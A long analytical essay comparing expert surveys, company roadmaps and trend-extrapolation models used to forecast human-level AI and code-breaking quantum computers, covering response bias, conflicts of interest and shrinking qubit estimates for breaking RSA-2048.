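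In LEAP, the public's average rose by only 0.07 levels. General enthusiasm should have affected the public too, since they read about the same products, so the small rise slightly favors the view that the experts and superforecasters were responding to technical evidence. However, the public may just pay less attention to AI.

None of the surveys can fully separate changes in mood from responses to evidence. Respondents could help by stating in advance which results would change their forecasts and by how much. A later revision without such a result would then look like a change in mood. The difference will also become clearer over time, since a forecast that rose only because of excitement should fall back when the excitement fades.

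### Are these machines always 20 years away?

Skeptics in both fields often say the technology is always 15 to 25 years away. If so, experts learn nothing as the years pass, and their forecasts are worth very little.

For AI, the main evidence is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. In more than a third of them, the predicted arrival was 15 to 25 years away, the most common range. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

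Later checks have weakened the second finding more than the first. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, and they agreed that this was a mistake. In its own analysis of the data, AI Impacts found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, so a predictor's background matters. It also found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AGI a similar number of years away, which supports the skeptics.

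But these were mostly public statements by people who had chosen to make a prediction. Someone who expects AI in 20 years is more likely to write a book about it than someone who expects it in 150 years. AI Impacts found that public predictions tend to be earlier than survey answers. A cluster at 15 to 25 years may therefore result more from which predictions people publish than from what most researchers believe. Almost two-thirds of the predictions also fell outside that range.

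In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. This doesn't support the saying that the technology is always about 20 years away, because the first two forecasts were much longer than that and the wait nearly halved in seven years.

The saying that a technology is always the same number of years away used to fit quantum computing better. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) put code-breaking machines 12 to 15 years away, and Inside Quantum Technology summarized the 2021 GRI survey's middle estimate as fifteen years. The pooled forecast in the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* reaches a 50% chance sooner, in 10 to 15 years. Between 2022 and 2025 the expected wait shortened by about four years, so the expected date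 stopped receding and moved slightly earlier.

Forecasters could predict the same wait in every survey without being irrational. An expert who thinks a machine has a 4% chance of arriving each year until it arrives will always give it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, since 0.96¹⁷ is almost exactly 0.5. That could be reasonable for an invention that depends on a single unpredictable insight. It is harder to defend for a quantum computer, whose builders can measure how far they still have to go. As error rates fall and attacks need fewer qubits, the yearly chance should rise and the wait should shrink.

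## Who answers, who asks and what they stand to gain

Many of the people who answer these surveys, and some who run them, benefit if others believe a particular forecast. A physicist may find it easier to fund a laboratory if a CRQC seems close, and a company that sells quantum-safe encryption gains customers when banks worry about one. These interests are a reason to check who answers and whether people with more at stake answer differently, although they don't make a forecast wrong.

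### Who is on each panel

The GRI panel shrank by about 30% between 2023 and 2025, to 26 people. According to Ivezic's commentary on the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, twelve were in Europe, nine in North America, three in Asia and two in Oceania. None were in China, although respondents saw it as the country most likely to challenge North America's lead within five years. Experts outside China can read Chinese papers but are unlikely to know about unpublished work there.

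The panel includes Peter Shor, whose algorithm created the threat, and Daniel Gottesman, a pioneer of quantum error correction. But Ivezic counts relatively few people from companies building large quantum computers or from national laboratories doing classified research. These people may have the best information, but also the strongest reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

AI Impacts recruits on a larger scale. For the 2023 ESPAI, it collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022.

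Grace and colleagues worked hard to get even that many responses. They first offered one small group of authors $50 and another nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, they described the topic only as "the future of AI progress."

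In October 2025, AI Impacts replied to critics who considered the response rate low. It cited an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did well at getting people to respond, but not that the 85% who didn't respond would have given similar answers.

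### What the other 85% might think

In the half of the 2023 sample that received fixed years, the mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18%. If the authors who did not respond would have averaged 8%, the mean for all authors would be

0.15 × 18 + 0.85 × 8 = 9.5%

That error is much larger than the survey's sampling error, which is at most 1.3 percentage points. Without any assumption about the authors who did not answer, the mean for everyone could be anywhere from 3% to 88%. Nobody believes the extremes, but only evidence about those authors can narrow the range, however large the sample is.

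Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

These differences matter only if the groups also make different forecasts. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their region. If people educated in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for this would make the average forecast less than a year earlier.

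The shortage of industry researchers is unlikely to matter much more. If they made up 18% of respondents and 30% of non-respondents, and expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, correcting for the imbalance would move the average by about one year. Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link to beliefs about HLMI.

Such checks can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar public profiles. For example, two professors might be the same age, work in the same country and have equally many citations, but one opens the survey because they are excited about AI, while the other deletes the email because they think long-range forecasts are silly.

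It is possible to work out how strong this kind of selection would have to be. If people with a certain view are *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else, then

true odds = observed odds / *k*

Among respondents asked to name years, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years away. About half therefore expected it at least that soon, which makes the observed odds 1 to 1. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true odds would be 1 to 2, and only a third of all authors would share it.

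A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, considered this problem for the answers about AI risk and thought a threefold effect implausibly large because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. That reasoning is sensible for risk but less reassuring for timelines, since people who expect rapid progress might be drawn to that topic.

Most of the checks in AI Impacts' reply also concern risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. The median for the whole sample was the same, so enthusiasts for the subject can't be responsible for it. The reply doesn't include the same comparison for HLMI dates, though anyone could make it with the published data.

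Of the 3,270 people who opened AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of those who did answer reached the end, so few people quit after seeing the questions. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos, and response rates barely changed, which suggests that the organizers' reputation did not draw people in.

For a 2024 round, whose results had not appeared by October 2025, AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 gave any, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent effects they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts admits that some bias probably remains and suggests paying some people much more than $50. If those who answered only for the larger sum gave dates similar to everyone else's, the people who never answer would probably not be very different either. Mosca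 and Piani could start more simply, by publishing how many people they invite.

### The people who run the surveys

Michele Mosca, who co-writes the GRI reports, is also the chief executive of evolutionQ and stands to gain when organizations buy its quantum-safe products. Mosca and Piani's 2024 report discloses this potential conflict of interest near the front. A few pages later, it says people who manage cyber-risk should not wait, because solutions "are available today."

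The advice may be right, and the declaration helps readers judge it. The published answer counts help more, but readers can't tell from them whether inviting different experts would have changed the result. Mosca and Piani also decide which findings to emphasize, and their company's business gives them little reason to emphasize the doubters.

Critics can have interests too. Ivezic runs a consulting firm in the field and recommends his own forecasting tool as an alternative to the survey. But readers can check the objections to the small panel against the published numbers.

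Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that AI Impacts is influenced by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace replied that denouncing the movement would hardly settle the matter, and pointed to her writing on the arguments against AI causing extinction. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both also fund work on AI risk.

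AI Impacts answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. This addresses the concern about deliberate distortion, but not the concern that people worried about AI are more likely to want this survey and to choose its questions. The way AI Impacts reports its timelines is better evidence of good faith. It registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance, released the anonymized answers and published the FAOL date of 2116, which is too distant to cause much alarm.

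### Company roadmaps and the quantum panel

Quantum hardware companies publish roadmaps that state how many qubits they plan to have by given years. Investors read them, so a company has an obvious reason to be ambitious. Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, converted three roadmaps into dates for breaking RSA-2048. For each company they calculated

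logical qubits in year *t* = *R*(*t*) / (*c* × 0.77^(*t* − 2025))

Here *R*(*t*) is the planned number of physical qubits, extended along an exponential curve after the roadmap ends, and *c* is the number of physical qubits that one logical qubit needs at the start. This requirement is assumed to fall by 23% a year. RSA-2048 becomes breakable once there are enough logical qubits for Shor's algorithm.

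| Company | Type of qubit | Physical qubits per logical qubit at the start | RSA-2048 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Superconducting circuits | 264 | 2034 |
| IonQ | Trapped ions | 32 | 2033 |
| QuEra | Neutral atoms | 100 | 2028 |

The pooled forecast in the 2025 GRI survey passes 50% between 2036 and about the start of 2041, so the dates in the table are 2 to 13 years earlier. Mejia and colleagues, whose laboratory receives funding from the consulting firm Accenture, call the roadmaps overly optimistic, QuEra's in particular. The 23% comes from IBM's past and planned machines. Mejia and colleagues also applied it to the other two companies, for which they had no comparable figures, so those companies' dates depend partly on IBM's data.

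A roadmap gives the date by which a plan should succeed, whereas the GRI panel estimates the chance that anyone succeeds, so the gap between them is less damning than it looks. Someone who gave each of these three companies only a 15% chance of breaking RSA-2048 on schedule would expect each roadmap to fail. But if the companies' chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed by 2034 would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, which is well inside the panel's ten-year range of 28 to 49%.

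Some roadmaps also deserve more trust than others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated claims about quantum computing, writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* (2025) that some companies are trying to solve the real technical problems, while others have concentrated on going public and selling a story to investors and governments. He accuses IonQ of misleading governments about what quantum computers will be good for, but says the experiments of 2025 made the 2028 and 2029 plans of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum more credible.

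Aaronson takes QuEra's plans more seriously than Mejia and colleagues did earlier that year. An IonQ investor responded to the criticism by suggesting that Aaronson must be trying to profit from it, perhaps by betting against the company's shares. Such accusations are easy to make and don't settle whether the company's technical claims are true.

### AI leaders and their employees

The leaders of AI companies also give much earlier dates than expert panels do. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some of their predictions. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said something that could reasonably be called AGI was five to ten years away.

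The LEAP experts' median year for AGI was 2050, assuming that most panelists agree it has arrived before 2100. Leaders' public remarks differ from this partly because definitions of AGI vary, and a public remark may not be a median forecast. But a gap of 15 years or more is hard to explain by wording alone.

Companies that raise money to build AGI benefit when investors believe it is close. The incentive may be weaker for Hassabis, whose company belongs to Google and doesn't need to find its own investors, and his date is the latest of the three. That fits the idea that fundraising leads people to give earlier dates, but three people are far too few to test it. People who already expected AGI soon were also more likely to start an AGI company.

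LEAP is a better test because it includes industry staff alongside other experts. Its first three rounds had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of groups on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The institute found no sign that industry staff were more optimistic.

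That conclusion is a little too strong for the companies at the frontier, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 had expected faster progress on every question by one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average), the industry average would have risen by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nearly 90 of the 408 comparisons should then have been significant. If they had been more optimistic by only half a standard deviation, about 37 should have been significant, close to the 32 in the survey.

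The results therefore make a large, consistent bias among these employees unlikely, but not a moderate one. They also make it less likely that inside knowledge is the main reason the employees' leaders give early dates. Senior technical staff see much of the same unpublished research, so if it pointed clearly to AGI within two or three years, their forecasts should have been noticeably earlier than those of the other experts.

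Academics could have the opposite bias, because a professor who predicts AGI too early may look foolish, while few people will remember one who was too cautious. More than half of LEAP's computer scientists and almost 80% of its economists are professors, but the institute found no systematic difference between their forecasts and those of industry staff. Either this caution has little effect on the forecasts or it affects people in industry about as much.

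### Bias or inside knowledge?

In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* (April 2026), Aaronson reported that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction now thought a machine able to break deployed encryption "ought to be possible by around 2029." He trusts their judgment on this more than his own, but added that they might be overoptimistic. The 2024 GRI panel had given a CRQC only a 5 to 14% chance by 2029.

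How much this report should change someone's mind depends on what the same people would say if the machine were not close. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance of a CRQC by 2029 and thinks that, if one is really coming by then, there is a 90% chance that the hardware experts would say so. If they are careful people who would make the same prediction wrongly only 10% of the time, the probability rises to

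(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

If they are enthusiasts who would make it wrongly 60% of the time, it rises only to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 14%

Inside knowledge and wishful thinking would produce the same gap between insiders and the panel, so the gap can't show whether knowledge or optimism explains the insiders' answers.

The experts' statement deserves more trust than a public sales pitch would, because they were talking to a colleague known for attacking hype. But Aaronson doesn't name them, say how many there were or report whether other experts gave later dates. "Ought to be possible" is also weaker than a prediction that someone will build the machine on time.

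The best-informed experts often have the most to gain. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that a team at the California Institute of Technology had published a design for a code-breaking computer with only tens of thousands of qubits, and had formed a company to build it. The discovery gave the physicists both better information and a financial stake, so a survey that excluded everyone with such a stake would also lose much of the knowledge.

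Besides money, quantum computing companies have an interest in justifying their work. Aaronson describes them arguing that a CRQC is coming anyway, so it is better for American firms to build one openly than for Chinese or Russian intelligence to do so in secret. An early date makes that argument more persuasive. Aaronson asks whether the reasoning is suspiciously convenient and compares it with AI companies' claims that racing toward dangerous AI is the safest course.

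Early dates also come from people outside the hardware companies. Bernstein (2026) pointed to slides from 2023 that gave a 50% chance of a public machine breaking RSA-2048 by 2032, and of a secret one doing so by 2029. Bernstein designs encryption meant to resist quantum computers, so he has some stake in the answer too. But anyone could check the reason given in the slides, which was that forecasters often ignore improvements in algorithms. In 2025, Gidney's calculation sharply lowered the estimate of the hardware an attack would need.

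Forecasts of intermediate steps can help too, because they can be checked sooner. In a comment on Aaronson's 2025 post, Gidney put the chance above 90% that at least one group would reach an error rate of one in a trillion for a basic logical operation before 2030. If insiders' forecasts of such steps prove well calibrated, their dates for a CRQC will deserve more weight, whatever their interests. But outsiders may have less to check in future, because Aaronson expects researchers to stop publishing detailed estimates of what an attack requires, and thinks some may have stopped already.

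### Planning for the early tail

Someone responsible for encrypted data can't wait for this question to be settled. They can use Mosca's rule of thumb (the Mosca inequality): their data are at risk if the years the data must stay secret (*x*) plus the years migration will take (*y*) exceed the years until an attack (*z*).

If a company's business plans must stay secret for five years and its migration will take three, *x* + *y* is eight years. In the 2024 GRI survey, the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of a CRQC after 13 to 18 years. The company looks safe if *z* is set at 13 years. But if the probability rises in a straight line between the five-year and ten-year horizons, the survey's forecasts imply a 13 to 26% chance that a CRQC arrives within eight years.

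Suppose the company could avoid a $100 million loss by spending an extra $5 million on a faster migration. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 5%. The company should therefore act, even though it probably has more than eight years. This decision depends on the early tail of the forecast, the chance that the machine comes unusually soon, and hardly at all on the median.

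In 2024, Mosca and Piani applied this kind of reasoning to their lower ten-year average of about 19% and concluded that many organizations may already face an intolerable risk "requiring urgent action." Their conclusion is sound, and they were right to base it on the lower figure. But a reader who hears only the call for urgent action may assume that they expect a CRQC within ten years, although their survey estimates imply that there will probably be none by then.

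A single retelling can turn a warning into a forecast. *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) introduced Aaronson's post by saying that hardware experts "now expect" a code-breaking quantum computer by around 2029. Aaronson had reported that some of them thought it ought to be possible, and had added, "I'm not a timing guy."

The company in the example should make the same decision at 13% as at 26%, so a moderately biased survey would not harm it. This also means that sensible precautions are not evidence that the forecast behind them is accurate.

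### Are AI surveys warnings too?

AI Impacts uses its results about risk in a similar way. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction), and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. AI Impacts argues that even unreliable guesses disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about such outcomes.

This argument holds even if the response bias was large. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond as others, the true share giving at least a 10% chance would be about 17% instead of 38%. That would be a very different picture of the field, but roughly one researcher in six would still be seriously concerned.

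The early tail matters for AI timelines as well. The pooled 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and a government might reasonably prepare for that possibility while expecting a much later date. But the government could not do the company's calculation, because there is no agreed value of *y* to compare with the forecast. Nobody knows how many years it would take to make such systems safe or adapt the economy to them.

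The remedies differ too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024, and a company can estimate the cost of adopting them. Slowing AI development could delay medical advances and economic growth, but people disagree about how large those delays would be and how much danger they would prevent. Without an agreed threshold like the company's 5%, it may matter a great deal whether the chance of HLMI within a few years is 5% or 20%. AI Impacts recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact figures.

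## Where surveys and trend models disagree

A forecaster can put a date on a CRQC without asking any experts. The usual method is to estimate how large a quantum computer the attack needs, extrapolate the growth of existing machines and find the year in which the two lines cross. If today's best machine has *H* qubits, its successors double in size every *d* years and the attack needs *R* qubits, the wait in years is

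*d* × log₂(*R* / *H*)

If the best machine had a thousand qubits and the count doubled every two years, reaching a million would take ten doublings, or about 20 years. The formula doesn't directly include anyone's optimism or pessimism, but people still have to choose *R* and *d*. The two quantum models below put a CRQC later than the GRI panel does. In AI, models that extrapolate recent progress give much earlier dates than the broad surveys.

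### Extrapolating hardware records

The number of qubits alone is a poor measure of progress, because a large machine with a high error rate may not support even one logical qubit. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, therefore combined the number of physical qubits *N* and the error rate *p* of operations on pairs of qubits in one index, which they call generalized logical qubits:

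index = *N* / [4 × log(√10 × *p* / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(10⁻² / *p*) + 1]²

Here 10⁻¹⁸ is the target error rate for a logical qubit. The other constant, 10⁻², is roughly the physical error rate at which the surface code, the leading error-correction method for superconducting chips, stops working. If one operation in a thousand fails, the bracket equals 63, so each logical qubit takes 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. If one in ten thousand fails, the bracket equals 30 and the number falls to 900.

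Sevilla and Riedel set the target at 4,100 on this index because earlier work had estimated that Shor's algorithm needs about 4,098 logical qubits. They collected 39 data points on superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020 and kept only machines with more qubits or a lower error rate than any before. They fitted one exponential trend to the record qubit counts and another to the record error rates, then combined the two. To test how much the result depended on individual machines, they resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the calculation. The index passed 4,100 by mid-2039 in 5% of the repetitions, by early 2050 in half and by mid-2058 in 95%.

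The paper describes its model as optimistic because it follows only the best machines, leaves out the difficulty of improving size and error rate at the same time, and assumes that exponential growth will last for decades. According to the paper, anyone who expects a CRQC before 2039 has to expect progress to speed up. But the researchers don't present the percentages as their full beliefs, and other choices of data changed the dates a lot. For example, starting the data in 2014, when superconducting machines with more than two qubits appeared, made the earliest dates much earlier.

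Sevilla and Riedel compared their results with the 2019 GRI survey, in which 22.7% of the experts thought a CRQC likely or highly likely by 2030 and 50% thought so by 2035. They call their results "more pessimistic but broadly comparable," which understates the gap. If "likely" meant above 70%, as in later editions, the panel's average probability for 2035 was at least 35%, while the model's was less than 5%.

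Resampling shows how much the trend depends on particular machines, but it can't reveal a mistake in the target, because the target stays at 4,100 in every repetition.

### How the attack got cheaper

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. The estimate assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each linked only to its nearest neighbors, with one error per thousand operations. It also assumes that each round of error correction takes a microsecond and that the control system reacts within 10 microseconds.

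Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, kept all of those assumptions and cut the number of qubits by a factor of more than 20. The 2019 design needed over 6,000 logical qubits. The newer one needs about 1,400, because it works with remainders after division by small primes, which fit in short registers, instead of with full 2,048-bit numbers. Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment, so Gidney stores 1,280 of them in a dense form that takes 430 physical qubits each. The other 131 stay in a form that is quicker to use and takes 1,352 each. With 170,352 physical qubits of workspace, the total is

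1,280 × 430 + 131 × 1,352 + 170,352 = 897,864

which Gidney rounds up to a million for safety. The price is time. Factoring one number takes about nine runs of 12 hours each, or five days after allowing for failed runs.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changed one of them. It allows links between more distant qubits, so one block of hardware can protect many logical qubits together. One such block holds 16 logical qubits in 1,620 physical ones, or about 100 each. If one operation in a thousand fails, as Gidney assumed, the smallest machine in the paper has 94,000 physical qubits and takes up to a month. The team's error simulations used a thorough but slow method of working out which errors had occurred, and the team left designing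 a method fast enough for a real machine to future work.

The lowest figure so far comes from the company Alice & Bob, which builds a different kind of superconducting qubit called a "cat qubit." Cat qubits suffer very few bit flips, so error correction can concentrate on phase flips. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe et al., 2026) puts the requirement at 22,593 cat qubits running for 3.14 days.

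That design assumes no bit flips, which in practice means that each qubit goes about 100 years between them. Even then, 22,593 qubits running for three days would have about two bit flips in total, compared with 1.7 million if each qubit flipped once an hour. Londe's team estimates that an extra layer of error correction could cope with hourly flips but would double the machine to about 45,000 qubits.

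| Estimate | Physical qubits | Run time | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 107 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026, smallest machine at Gidney's error rate | 94,000 | Up to a month | Up to 68 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026, one-day version | 381,000 | 1 day | 9 million |
| Londe, 2026, smallest machine | 22,593 (cat qubits) | 3.14 days | 1.7 million |
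| Londe, 2026, fast version | 611,000 (cat qubits) | 1.25 hours | 0.8 million |

The last column multiplies the number of qubits by the hours they run. Between 2019 and 2025 it fell by only a third, so most of the twentyfold reduction in qubits came from running a smaller machine for much longer. Gidney's machine would therefore exceed the GRI survey's 24-hour limit, as would the smallest designs from 2026. Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) presents the result as a trade-off between size and speed, but headlines usually report only one number.

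### Why a qubit is not a standard unit

The four qubit estimates, which range from 20 million down to 22,593, count different things, so a line drawn through them is a poor basis for extrapolation. A cat qubit that almost never flips is harder to make than an ordinary superconducting qubit, and a grid with long-range links is harder to wire than one without them. Part of the saving in qubits therefore comes from assuming hardware that is harder to build.

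The number of qubits needed depends on the hardware's speed as well as its reliability. Trapped ions and neutral atoms may need a millisecond for each round of error correction, a thousand times longer than superconducting circuits. On hardware that slow, the design by Webster and colleagues needs 2.7 million physical qubits to finish within a month if one operation in ten thousand fails, and 9.5 million if one in a thousand does. Finishing within a day would take 108 million even at the lower error rate. The same design can need anywhere from 53,000 to 108 million qubits, depending on the hardware and the deadline.

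The published totals also depend on every qubit working. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's million-qubit figure is for a perfect grid, while real chips have defective qubits that raise the number needed.

### What a moving target does to the forecast

Sevilla and Riedel's target of 4,100 logical qubits corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of one in a thousand. That was a sensible figure in 2020, close to the 20 million that Gidney and Ekerå had calculated. If attacks keep needing fewer qubits, a model that holds this target fixed will predict codebreaking too late.

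The model's median dates allow a rough estimate of how late. They are early 2030 for reaching an index of 1 and early 2050 for reaching 4,100, which is 12 doublings in 20 years, or one every 20 months. Replacing 16 million qubits with Gidney's 900,000 removes about four doublings and moves the median from 2050 to 2043. The one-day version of the Pinnacle design, which meets the GRI survey's time limit, removes more than five and gives 2041, at the late end of the range from the 2025 GRI survey.

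This correction is crude because growth on the index isn't perfectly steady, the hardware data still end in 2020, and the Pinnacle design needs better wiring than the model accounts for. Even so, updating the target removes most of the disagreement between this model and the latest survey. The experts on the panel knew that attacks might come to require fewer resources, which the model didn't allow for.

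### A median between two forecasts

*Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), an assessment of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, assumes that the number of physical qubits needed to break their elliptic-curve encryption will fall. The lowest estimate of that requirement is just under half a million. In the paper's thousands of simulations, the best machine doubles in size every 1 to 2.5 years and the requirement halves every 4 to 20 years. Each simulation then adds a lag of 2 to 12 years between having enough physical qubits and operating them as an error-corrected computer.

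If the requirement halves every *h* years, the gap closes from both sides and the wait becomes

log₂(*R* / *H*) / (1/*d* + 1/*h*)

Suppose *H* is 1,100 qubits, about the size of the largest machines in 2026, and *R* is 500,000. With *d* at 1.75 years and *h* at 12 years, the middle of their ranges, the wait is 13.5 years and the lines cross at the end of 2039. That is almost exactly when survey respondents expect a CRQC. Adding a seven-year lag moves the date to late 2046, and starting from one of the higher published estimates, which go up to about 320 million qubits, moves it even later. The simulations as a whole center on about 2052.

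The lag is a judgment about how hard the engineering will be, much like the judgments a survey collects, though Gershteyn and Alber call this the physics side of their forecast.

Gershteyn and Alber then blended the simulations with expert surveys, which center on 2038 to 2040, giving each equal weight. The resulting curve has two humps, and its median falls near 2046, in the trough between them. That year is not especially likely according to either the surveys or the simulations. Gershteyn and Alber rightly tell readers to ignore the median and use the cumulative chances instead, which are about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

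The one-in-six figure needs care too. With a quarter of the weight on the surveys, the chance by 2035 is about 8%, and with three-quarters it is about 24%. If *s* is the surveys' own figure and *m* is that of the simulations, then

0.25*s* + 0.75*m* = 8% and 0.75*s* + 0.25*m* = 24%

which gives *s* = 32% and *m* = 0. The simulations make a CRQC by 2035 practically impossible, and the blended figure is simply half of what the surveys say. Someone planning for the early tail therefore learns little from the blend, and has to decide how far to trust the experts.

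### Three ways to date an automated programmer

AI has no equivalent of Gidney's estimate of how many qubits an attack needs, because nobody can calculate how capable a system must be to do every job. Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress therefore have to guess the requirement, and they usually start with a narrower milestone.

The best-known models come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Its forecasts use three milestones:

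- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Until the summer of 2026, the group used a trend from METR to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. METR measures AI systems by how long the programming tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The Mythos preview could complete three-hour tasks. If an Automated Coder must complete tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, the task length has to double a little over nine times. At one doubling every four months, that takes about three years.

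The trouble is that nobody knows whether a year is the right length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that perhaps no finite length is enough. In August they therefore added two other methods. Their favorite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If *u* is the uplift, they assume that *u* − 1 grows exponentially, so the wait is

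doubling time × log₂((*u* at the milestone − 1) / (*u* today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Those estimates imply that an Automated Coder would arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or 21, months, in May 2028.

These inputs come partly from survey answers. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study of programmers at work measured 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered its own figures too low because people who valued AI were less willing to take part. Starting the formula from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date by a year, to 2029.

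The third method relates AI capabilities to the leading AI company's revenue and uses a guess of how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is fairly weak support, since the same people chose the inputs for every method and already had a date in mind.

### Revisions in 2026

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
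|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The first three rows give medians. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster growth on METR's measure. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, which on its own would take about 14 months off the simple calculation above. Kokotajlo also cut the required task length from three years to one, which takes off another six months.

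The medians hide a lot of uncertainty. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Eli Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Both used the same model, but with different inputs and personal adjustments. A trend model makes such differences easier to trace but doesn't remove them.

The latest revision was the most dramatic and concerned a harder milestone. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. The AI Futures Project put the part due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. Under its August model, a figure that high was very unlikely,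 with less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Kokotajlo's previous median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about the end of 2028. One of their methods, which keeps only the simulated futures in which AI has already sped up progress by 1.7 times, gives a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

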